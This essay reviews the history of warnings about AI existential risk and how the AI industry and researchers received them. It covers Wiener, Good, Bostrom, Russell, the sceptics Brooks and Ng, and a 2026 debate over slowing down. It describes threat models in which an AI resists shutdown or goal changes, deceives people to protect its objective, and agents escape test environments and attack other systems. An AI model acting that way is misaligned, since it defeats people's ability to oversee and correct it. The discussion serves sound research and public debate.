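# How the AI industry received warnings about AI risk, and the case for not letting them overshadow the benefits

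## The warnings and who gave them

Since the mid-twentieth century, scientists have warned that machines more capable than people could escape human control. Until the 2020s, these warnings came mostly from individual academics, and few of the people building artificial intelligence (AI) repeated them. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI companies, backed slower AI development, while the heads of Meta and the chip maker Nvidia rejected the idea, according to Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*.

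An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes a future in which people survive but never regain control of their own affairs. Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. Those who gave the warnings worry that progress could then become too fast for people to supervise.

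### What the warners fear

The two basic fears are that people will use a capable system to do harm, and that a capable system will pursue a goal its makers specified badly and they will fail to stop it in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers both, listing cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". Its third category, systemic risks, covers effects on jobs and human autonomy, according to IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

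Misuse is the easier case to picture. Someone asks a system for help breaking into a hospital's network or growing a dangerous virus, and the system gives competent help. The danger here comes from the system doing what its user wants, not from a malfunction, so AI safety requires more than alignment with users' wishes.

Norbert Wiener gave the clearest early account of the badly specified goal, and it is still one of the best. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He gave the account as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The paper argues against a reassuring belief of the time, that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put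 into it.

Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program gives a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the value of the pieces or their freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. The newer programs also went back over past games and changed the weights to fit the games they had won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. The programmer had chosen the features but no longer controlled the strategy.

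Wiener then imagined a military letting a learning machine decide whether to launch a nuclear war. The machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on war games, which need rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country values, including its own survival. This could happen without any malice or defect in the machine, because the people who wrote the scoring rules left something out.

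A bad goal is less dangerous if someone can switch the machine off, but Wiener warned that people may not know they need to intervene until a fast machine has already finished. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner can stop production at any time, but he is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast to correct had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

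More than fifty years later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about a far more capable machine. In his best-known example a superintelligence wants only more paper clips and brings about the end of humanity in getting them. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, explained that he meant the example to correct a habit of picturing such machines as clever, bookish people. Two claims support it, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, laid out:

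- The orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence measures how well an agent achieves its goals, so a brilliant agent could devote itself to counting blades of grass.
- The instrumental convergence thesis: whatever its final goal, an agent will probably find certain intermediate goals useful. It can make few paper clips if someone switches it off, changes its goal or denies it materials, so it has reason to protect itself, keep its goal as it is and acquire resources.

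Together, the two claims describe a worse problem than Wiener's bottle factory. The factory's owner notices the mistake too late, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence would have a reason to prevent the correction. Giving the machine kinder goals would not obviously help. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's whom Brundage cites, imagined an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" that seals everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. How likely any of this is depends on whether a machine could ever become capable enough to resist its makers, and most of the early disagreement was about that.

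### From Wiener to the AI companies

Others had raised the concern before Wiener. He credited the novelist Samuel Butler with foreseeing in the nineteenth century that machines might take over from people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing as expecting in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage "take control".

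I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, took the next step in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He considered a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

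Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he called it the last invention people would ever need to make. But he added a condition that later writers often drop when they quote him, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". After Good's death, the documentary maker James Barrat found among his papers a biographical note that Good had written in the third person for an award in 1998. Barrat relates in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good by then suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would keep countries from holding the machines back. The same worry about competition also appears in the arguments of 2026.

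AI risk reached a wide public with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. Brundage noted that the earlier literature had consisted mostly of conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. The Oxford Martin School's page for the book includes Bostrom's comparison of people to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom cautiously gave human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and thought the outcome could range from extremely good to human extinction.

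Famous people soon gave similar warnings. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, discussing the software that helped him speak, said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed people would stay in charge "for a decently long time". The same article noted that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had called AI "our biggest existential threat". Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, and in January 2015 Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, agreed with him in an answer on Reddit. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* quoted the answer. Gates expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent,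 which he thought could be a good thing, but to become a concern a few decades later. Sam Altman wrote in a 2015 essay that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). He and Musk helped found OpenAI by the end of that year.

Two public statements in 2023 turned scattered remarks into something closer to a movement. The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. They wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules that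 independent auditors could check. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made clear that other AI research could go on, as could the use of systems already on the market, so the request was narrower than many people supposed.

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and two leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A few DeepMind researchers also signed, but the institute's list of prominent signatories did not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. No general pause followed.

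Those three heads did sign the second statement, which appeared on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The centre, a nonprofit, kept it short to make the gravest risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. The drawback was that people could sign it without agreeing on a single measure. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

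The signatories' prominence mattered more than their number. Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI and who had just left Google, headed the list, followed by Bengio. In 2015 Bengio had doubted that more computing power and knowledge would take machines far beyond human intelligence, and had suggested that research might reach a limit. The announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, noted that Meta was a major absence.

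In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposed a plan for slowing down. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all endorsed the general idea.

### Which industry?

The AI industry has several parts that stand to gain and lose different things, so it may not have a single view of the warnings.

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend heavily to train models and earn money from access to them. A slowdown would delay their products, but it could also protect the labs if it came with rules that were too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Labs in much the same position still disagree. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, holds that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at its own pace.

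Chip makers, the largest of which is Nvidia, sell the processors the labs use to train and run those models. Nvidia can prosper whichever lab is ahead, as long as they all keep buying, so a general slowdown threatens it more directly than a change of leader would. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that market forces are enough and that AI needs no new laws.

Open-model companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. The companies cannot recall a model once it is released. A rule requiring developers to monitor every user or withdraw a dangerous model would therefore be awkward for a frontier lab and close to impossible for an open-model company. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Microsoft head Satya Nadella welcomed more careful pacing in September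 2026 and added that both open and closed models must be able to thrive. Microsoft fits no single category, since it develops models, sells computing power and builds other companies' models into its products.

Investors who own part of a leading lab may gain from rules that keep competitors out, while those who back start-ups may lose from the same rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Donald Trump on technology, told the labs to "stop pretending" that their motives were purely altruistic, in a post quoted in Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Trade groups lobby governments for many companies at once. They tend to press for what their members have in common, usually lower costs and fewer legal duties, and their positions can hide real differences among the members.

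Such interests help explain who takes which side, but they do not show who is right. They also predict people's positions less well than one might expect. Emad Mostaque, for example, signed both of the 2023 statements while running Stability AI, a company known for publishing its models openly.

Five positions recur in the dispute, and many people hold more than one of them:

- The danger is remote: machines that could escape human control are too distant or too speculative to deserve much attention now.
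- Alarm forfeits benefits: fear of AI, and the restrictions that follow from it, will cost people cures, prosperity and knowledge that they could otherwise have had.
- Careful development suffices: testing, safeguards and common standards can contain the risks while the technology keeps advancing.
- Development must slow: AI is becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it, so companies and governments should deliberately hold back the pace.
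- The warnings serve the companies: talk of extinction makes the leading labs' products look powerful, invites rules that suit those labs and draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

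## The argument that dangerous AI was too remote to worry about

People who thought the danger remote had different reasons. Some held that a machine could never want anything of its own, others that the methods of the day could not lead to a dangerous machine, and others that the danger might be real but was centuries away. Many added that the public got its fears from films. A person can accept any one of these arguments without the rest, and some have held up much better than others.

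### No will of its own

In September 1960, Arthur Samuel of IBM published a refutation of Wiener's May 1960 paper in the same journal. Samuel had written a checkers program that learned to beat him, and Wiener had used IBM's checkers programs as evidence that machines can escape their makers' control. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the main part of Samuel's reply. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that people have not put in.

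Samuel knew that a program could surprise its programmer, and his argument allows for this. He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer also wrote. On this view, the checkers program's best strategies were still Samuel's, because he had told it to win and had written the rule by which it learned. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He meant both alternatives to sound absurd, but many scientists think of the brain as a physical mechanism and would readily accept something like the second.

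Samuel held this view for at least twenty years. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) commented on a more relaxed paper that Wiener wrote in the early 1950s, and conceded that computers had since gone well past the limits Wiener expected then. He now expected them to enter many more of the fields that Wiener had thought closed to them. But he called Wiener's later worry "almost paranoid", and still saw no danger from an independent will, because he did not think that greater capability brought computers any closer to having one.

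Later sceptics made the same point about particular motives. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then directing AI research at Facebook, argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in, and he saw no reason why anyone would.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, gave the fullest reply in *Human Compatible* (2019). His answer was the same as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. A capable robot told only to fetch the coffee will protect itself, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Such self-preservation is what Samuel meant by a subsidiary intention. Samuel was reassured that these intentions trace back to the programmer, but Russell was alarmed because the programmer never asked for them and might not foresee them.

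The roboticist Rodney Brooks had a better objection. He thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had given it would have to understand the trouble it was causing them. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued similarly that working out what people mean is part of intelligence, so a brilliant machine would not make elementary mistakes about it. Russell answered, in line with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that the machine might understand the trouble and still have no reason to care.

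Russell did think Brooks and Pinker had noticed something useful. People avoid upsetting others even in ways nobody has warned them about, because they care what others want and know they don't fully understand what that is. He proposed building machines that work the same way. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their wish to do so suggests it is making a mistake.

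Russell's reply defeats the claim that a machine without a will must be harmless, but it does not show that real AI systems will behave like the coffee robot. His argument is about what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. A system that readily gives up its objectives, or drops them at the end of each task, would have much less reason to resist its makers. Neither Samuel nor Russell could settle by argument which kind of system people would build.

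### Fears from films

In 2009 a group of leading researchers gave something close to the field's collective answer to warnings about AI. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had set up the panel the year before to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell. The other members included the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, and Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the best-known critics of the warnings.

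The members talked by email and phone for several months, and most of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. One of their three subgroups considered the fear of losing control. Members read earlier writing on Good's intelligence explosion and looked at research on rules for autonomous machines, including some that resembled Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. They also reviewed what the public expected of AI.

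*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. A subgroup of the panel suggested that researchers tell people outside the field how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, explain how AI could improve people's lives, and turn attention towards nearer problems that people could act on.

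The panel still wanted more research on understanding and verifying everything a complex system might do, so that fewer outcomes would be a surprise. Some members wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" and its possible varieties. The panel was distinctly worried about misuse. It pictured criminals or hostile governments using AI to study people at length and then secretly act against them, and it recommended starting security research before there was any evidence of such attacks. The New York Times reported in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that the researchers also asked what a criminal might do with a speech system that could pass for a human. Horvitz told the paper that some research might have to take place in a high-security laboratory.

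Horvitz and Selman reported the scepticism about loss of control without giving the reasons for it, which weakens their account. They came closest to a reason when they compared AI with the work of the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss new gene-splicing techniques. The biologists faced rapid developments and had recently halted some experiments, whereas AI had progressed gracefully, and its researchers often found the pace disappointing. In 2009 this was a fair reason to think that the danger was not close, but a poor reason to think it unlikely in the long run. The subgroup's proposal to reassure the public through outreach was also premature, because nobody had yet done the technical work that some panellists wanted to help show how likely an intelligence explosion was.

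The panel did offer an account of where the fear came from. Horvitz and Selman described a public worried by novels and films about robots that slip out of control, and by futurists who forecast either utopia or catastrophe. Horvitz went further in his interview with The New York Times, comparing the appeal of such ideas to that of the Rapture, when some Christians expect believers to be taken up to heaven. Brooks later made the same complaint and listed films from *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968 to *I, Robot* in 2004. In each, he wrote, a computer decides that people cannot be trusted to run things and starts murdering them.

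This argument doesn't show that the danger is unreal, because someone can get a true belief from a bad film. The warnings also differed from the films. Wiener's example of the bottle factory didn't involve a machine that resented its owner, and Russell wrote that a machine could deceive people to protect its objective without consciousness or free will, because the deception would simply be part of the best plan. Pointing to the films is a good answer to people who expect a resentful robot, and there were probably many of them in 2009. The panel also complained, reasonably, that while the public argued over utopia and catastrophe, few people were working out who would be liable when an automated system made a serious medical mistake.

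### No path from present methods

Brooks had spent decades building robots. He had founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was running a second company, Rethink Robotics, when Robohub published his essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* in November 2014. Well-known people from outside AI were beginning to speak of the danger, and Brooks advised them to relax.

He mainly argued that they had mistaken progress on one part of intelligence for progress on the whole. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on examples, had become very good at sorting things into classes, such as videos with and without cats. But a system that could pick out the cat videos did not know what a cat was, or that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander. It had no goals, and it could not explain how it knew what it knew or work out what would follow if it were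 wrong. A malevolent AI would need all of these abilities and a deep understanding of people.

Brooks used the Roomba to show how far AI still had to go. He thought it had perhaps more volition than any other robot in the world. When it detects dirt rattling in its suction system, it stops exploring and circles the spot until the rattling dies down. Yet it has no concept of a house and cannot tell a person from any other obstacle.

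He did not expect faster computers to close the gap. People had been flying winged aircraft for more than a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Faster computers had helped, but the engineers also had to work out the mathematics of how a wing stalls. He expected an AI with intentions of its own to require much harder discoveries, and thousands of people to make them.

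Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, also concluded from the state of software that dangerous AI was remote. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he pointed to machine translation. The systems of the time had processed practically every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people must learn very differently and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which requires people to label examples first, and that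 the supply of labelled data limited it. He was excited about methods that needed no labels, but wrote that although everyone hoped for a breakthrough there, nobody could predict when it would come.

Russell agreed with much of this. He thought several breakthroughs were still missing and that superhuman AI was quite unlikely to arrive within a few years, but he disagreed with Brooks and Ng that this was reassuring. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

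A report on AI's prospects from a long-term study based at Stanford went further than Brooks and Ng, stating that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Russell found no argument or evidence for this in the report. He compared the claim to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

Szilard's walk proves less than Russell wanted. Many hoped-for breakthroughs do not come, and Brooks had examples. Researchers on one project, Cyc, had spent some twenty years writing down common sense in millions of logical sentences, and no machine had gained even a simple understanding of the world from it. The Szilard case does show that experts cannot foresee an advance that depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Brooks and Ng described the systems of their day accurately. That gave them good grounds for saying they did not know when dangerous AI would come,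 but much weaker grounds for saying it was centuries off.

### Too far off to work on

In his most famous remark, Ng told Splinter that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that in a few hundred years people might have colonised Mars and overpopulation there might be killing them, but nobody could usefully work on that yet. AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and he did not know how to work productively on something so distant. He thought job losses were the more serious worry. Ng was still using the comparison two years later, when Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) quoted it in March.

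Brooks gave a similar timescale, calling it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. In support, he cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than anyone else and that both groups tended to predict it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Brooks concluded that everyone is guessing, but that would make his own "few hundred years" a guess too.

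Russell replied to Ng that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work on it. NASA already works on deflecting asteroids, although it knows of none that poses a significant risk in the next hundred years. Russell added that Bostrom had never claimed the danger was close.

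He also thought the comparison with Mars was bad. It sounds sensible partly because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

In *Russell's Human Compatible*, his review of the book for Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people were still very far from knowing even the rough outlines of such distant systems. His objection is the best defence of Ng's position. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers know roughly what it would take to push it aside. But in 2015 nobody knew how a dangerous AI would work, so researchers who tried to make one safe could easily have spent years on the wrong kind of machine.

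Even so, some useful work did not depend on knowing the design. For example, the AAAI panel, which included Ng, had already called for better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Russell was right that preparation takes time, and Ng was right that very early preparation is often wasted. But Ng had no good way of knowing how far away dangerous AI was, and his advice was sound if it was centuries away but reckless if it was a decade or two away.

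### Worse arguments

Brooks and Ng made a serious case, but many of their colleagues did not. Russell collected arguments that he had come across from well-known AI researchers. He declined to name them, on the grounds that people say regrettable things when their life's work seems under threat. The list includes:

- Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Russell's answer is that arithmetic is not the same thing as intelligence.
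- Horses are far stronger than people, and nobody demands proof that horses are safe. But strength does not equip a horse to take over the world either.
- No machine has ever killed millions of people, so none will. Everything that has happened had a first time.
- Nothing physical can be infinite, and that includes intelligence. A machine could be a great deal more intelligent than people without being infinitely so.
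- Nobody worries about a black hole appearing near the Earth. They would if most of the world's physicists were trying to make one.

Since Russell withheld the names, readers cannot check whether he presented the arguments fairly. The list is better evidence of how casually some researchers treated the subject than of how strong their side's case was.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his book, Russell reported that the most common response among AI researchers was that people can always switch the machine off. He answered that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that, so people could no more rely on the switch than they could beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by just putting stones on the right squares. This argument is convincing for a machine that outthinks people in general, but much less so for weaker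 systems, which people can and do switch off. It is harder to judge for systems in between.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued instead that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell pointed out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it.

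### How the forecasts have turned out

The forecasts about timing have held up poorly. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can translate, write software, discuss nearly any subject and prove new theorems, and companies run such models as agents that work through long tasks by themselves. Unlike the narrow classifiers that Brooks described, a language model can explain how a cat differs from a salamander and say what would follow if the explanation were false, though people still argue about how deeply it understands either animal. Ng was right that people learn from far less text than machines do, and that is still true, but machines became very capable without learning the way people learn.

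Language models were more or less the kind of breakthrough Ng had hoped for, because they learn mainly by predicting text, which nobody has to label first. The key paper behind them, "Attention Is All You Need", appeared in June 2017, three months after Ng repeated his Mars remark at Stanford.

Brooks has checked his own forecasts more openly than almost anyone else in the dispute. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions, and he has marked them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalled predicting that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that someone had already published the key paper for it. Both predictions were correct, but he admitted he had no idea it would be language models. He now expects people to surround these models with a great deal of machinery to keep them "boxed in", and thinks most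 of it has yet to be invented. In a 2014 essay he had called worrying about intentionally evil AI an immense waste of time. He may see no contradiction, since a model can be dangerous without being evil, but his current view is closer to Wiener's concern than his 2014 essay was.

Brooks's predictions about robots have been much more reliable. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, noted in the middle of the year that nobody had demonstrated a robot able to find its way around an ordinary cluttered home, and that no robot could reliably help an old person out of bed. He still does not expect a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does before 2050. These limits are only partly reassuring, because an AI agent with access to a computer network can do a lot of damage without a body. The AAAI panel had recognised this when it worried about malicious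 software that learns, but Brooks wrote in 2014 that a successfully malevolent AI would need hands or other tools that could "out manipulate people".

The panel's record is mixed. It was right about misuse, and criminals now use AI to imitate people's voices and defraud their relatives. The intelligence explosion it doubted has not clearly begun. Recursive self-improvement is under way, but people still direct the work, and researchers disagree about whether each advance will speed up the next as Good supposed.

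Samuel's claim is harder to judge, because people still disagree about whether AI systems have goals of their own. Some agents have broken out of test environments and attacked other computer systems. Samuel could have said that these agents were carrying out a task people gave them and had merely derived some unwelcome subsidiary intentions along the way. Russell could agree and add that this was the danger he had described. For safety, it may not matter much whether such intentions count as the machine's own.

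How long an AI agent's aims last matters more. An agent that forgets its aims when a task ends can do harm during the task, but it has little reason to plan against the people who will correct it next month, whereas one that kept its aims from day to day might. Brooks thinks no current AI system has an "ongoing existence" of this kind, and he does not expect a system that has one at even the level of a mouse before 2030. By his forecast, such a system could be less than four years away.

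## Why the warners were treated as outsiders, and what changed

Many AI researchers seem to have dismissed the warnings before looking closely at the arguments. They distrusted the people giving the warnings, and past embarrassments had made the field distrust anyone who talked about human-level machines. Most of the evidence about these motives is testimony, and several of the witnesses wanted the industry to take the warnings seriously, which may have biased their view of their opponents.

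### Strangers to the field

AI researchers once discussed the question of control themselves. Turing raised it, and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said people would need to keep computers' goals in line with their own, though he doubted this would be hard. But building a whole mind proved too difficult, so researchers split the problem into parts such as vision and speech. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) argued that researchers then came to see the consequences of success as distant or even silly, which left outsiders free to take up the subject.

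Some of those outsiders met in the 1990s in an online discussion group that the Extropy Institute in California ran for transhumanists, people who hope to overcome disease, ageing and even death through technology. The group favoured building superintelligence for that purpose. Bostrom joined in 1996. Another member later became the main founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published extensively on the dangers. In 2015 Bostrom wore an ankle band with the contact details of a company that would freeze his body when he died. This probably made him easy to dismiss for engineers who were struggling to get robots to do simple tasks such as opening a door, though it has no bearing on whether his argument is sound.

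Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the dispute was really about religion, and that one does not want to criticise other people's religions. Horvitz had known I. J. Good as a funny man who called many of his own ideas "partly baked", and was struck that people outside the field now studied Good's paper on the intelligence explosion like a Bible.

Bart Selman, who chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, gave the plainest account of its reaction. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, he recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He told Khatchadourian that the mood had been that the idea was interesting but academic, and was not going to happen. Selman is a good witness to what the members felt, but he did not say they found the warnings alarmist because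 they came from outsiders. Not everyone shared the mood, either. David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, said he would be uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years.

Science fiction made the subject even more embarrassing. Bostrom thought serious academics had stayed away because they did not want to be confused with the "cranks" who had traditionally occupied it. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) said that people who knew AI from films took AI researchers for mad scientists, while people who spent their days testing image software took Bostrom and Hawking for naive technophobes afraid of a robot uprising. Bostrom and MIRI were both guessing at what other people thought, and MIRI had an interest in the answer, since it existed to study the danger. Still, their guess fits what researchers said in public.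 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex".

Being an outsider cannot fully explain how the warnings were received, because Stuart Russell was as much an insider as anyone in AI. In 2014 he wrote an article about superintelligence with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists. MIRI complained that most people probably learned from the coverage only that Hawking thinks AI is scary. It added that many AI researchers were hearing the arguments second-hand, through melodramatic headlines and tweets.

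### A field that had promised too much

AI researchers had their own reasons to be wary of talk about human-level machines. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

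Governments lost patience with AI research in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1966 a US advisory committee found that no machine could yet translate general scientific text and that none was likely to soon, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. After a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973, Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that his field had always been on the border of respectability, and therefore of "crackpottery".

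Muehlhauser (2016), a former head of MIRI, read several histories of the field for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and got the impression that the field had learned from its early hype. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI even as a medium-term possibility. He knew of no survey between 1972 and 2005 that asked experts when it might arrive. He also found that journalists had exaggerated the early hype. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it and sent a letter of protest.

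The funding cuts are documented, and the histories agree that researchers became more careful about predictions. This caution plausibly also made them dismiss warnings, though this is an inference. They had trained themselves never to promise human-level AI, so a warning about superintelligence must have sounded like the same promise with a bad outcome. As a result, they often misunderstood Bostrom, who was less confident than the experts he had surveyed that such machines would come soon.

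Yoshua Bengio described a related habit of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He recalled a 1939 disagreement between Szilard and the physicist Enrico Fermi, who put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%. Fermi thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the chain reaction would happen and take precautions. AI researchers mostly took Fermi's approach, which is reasonable when deciding what to publish but a poor way to decide what to prepare for.

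### An accusation against their own work

A warning that AI might destroy humanity is also a claim that AI researchers may be doing something terrible. Russell suspected that this was why the Stanford-based report had declared superhuman robots probably impossible. In a passage that the blog Slate Star Codex quotes in its review of *Human Compatible*, he blamed "tribalism", an instinct to unite against an attack on AI. He gave no direct evidence for this suspicion, and he was arguing with the people whose motives he was describing.

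Bengio's account is more convincing because he was describing himself. He had worked on neural networks, the technique behind deep learning, since 1986. He read Russell's book before its publication in 2019 and understood the argument, but he still felt good about his research, "looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. He explained that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so the thought that it might be very destructive is painful, and they brush it aside or find a reassuring argument. He speculated that this might help explain why his colleagues disagreed so sharply, and he admitted that biases probably affected his own thinking too.

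Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, acknowledged the danger. At a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015, Bostrom asked him why he did the research if he thought governments would use it to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

The companies also had a commercial interest. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought several Facebook researchers, including LeCun. According to Metz, Zuckerberg feared lawmakers would think that companies like his might harm the world.

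### What changed in five years

Selman wrote in his slides that within five years of the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

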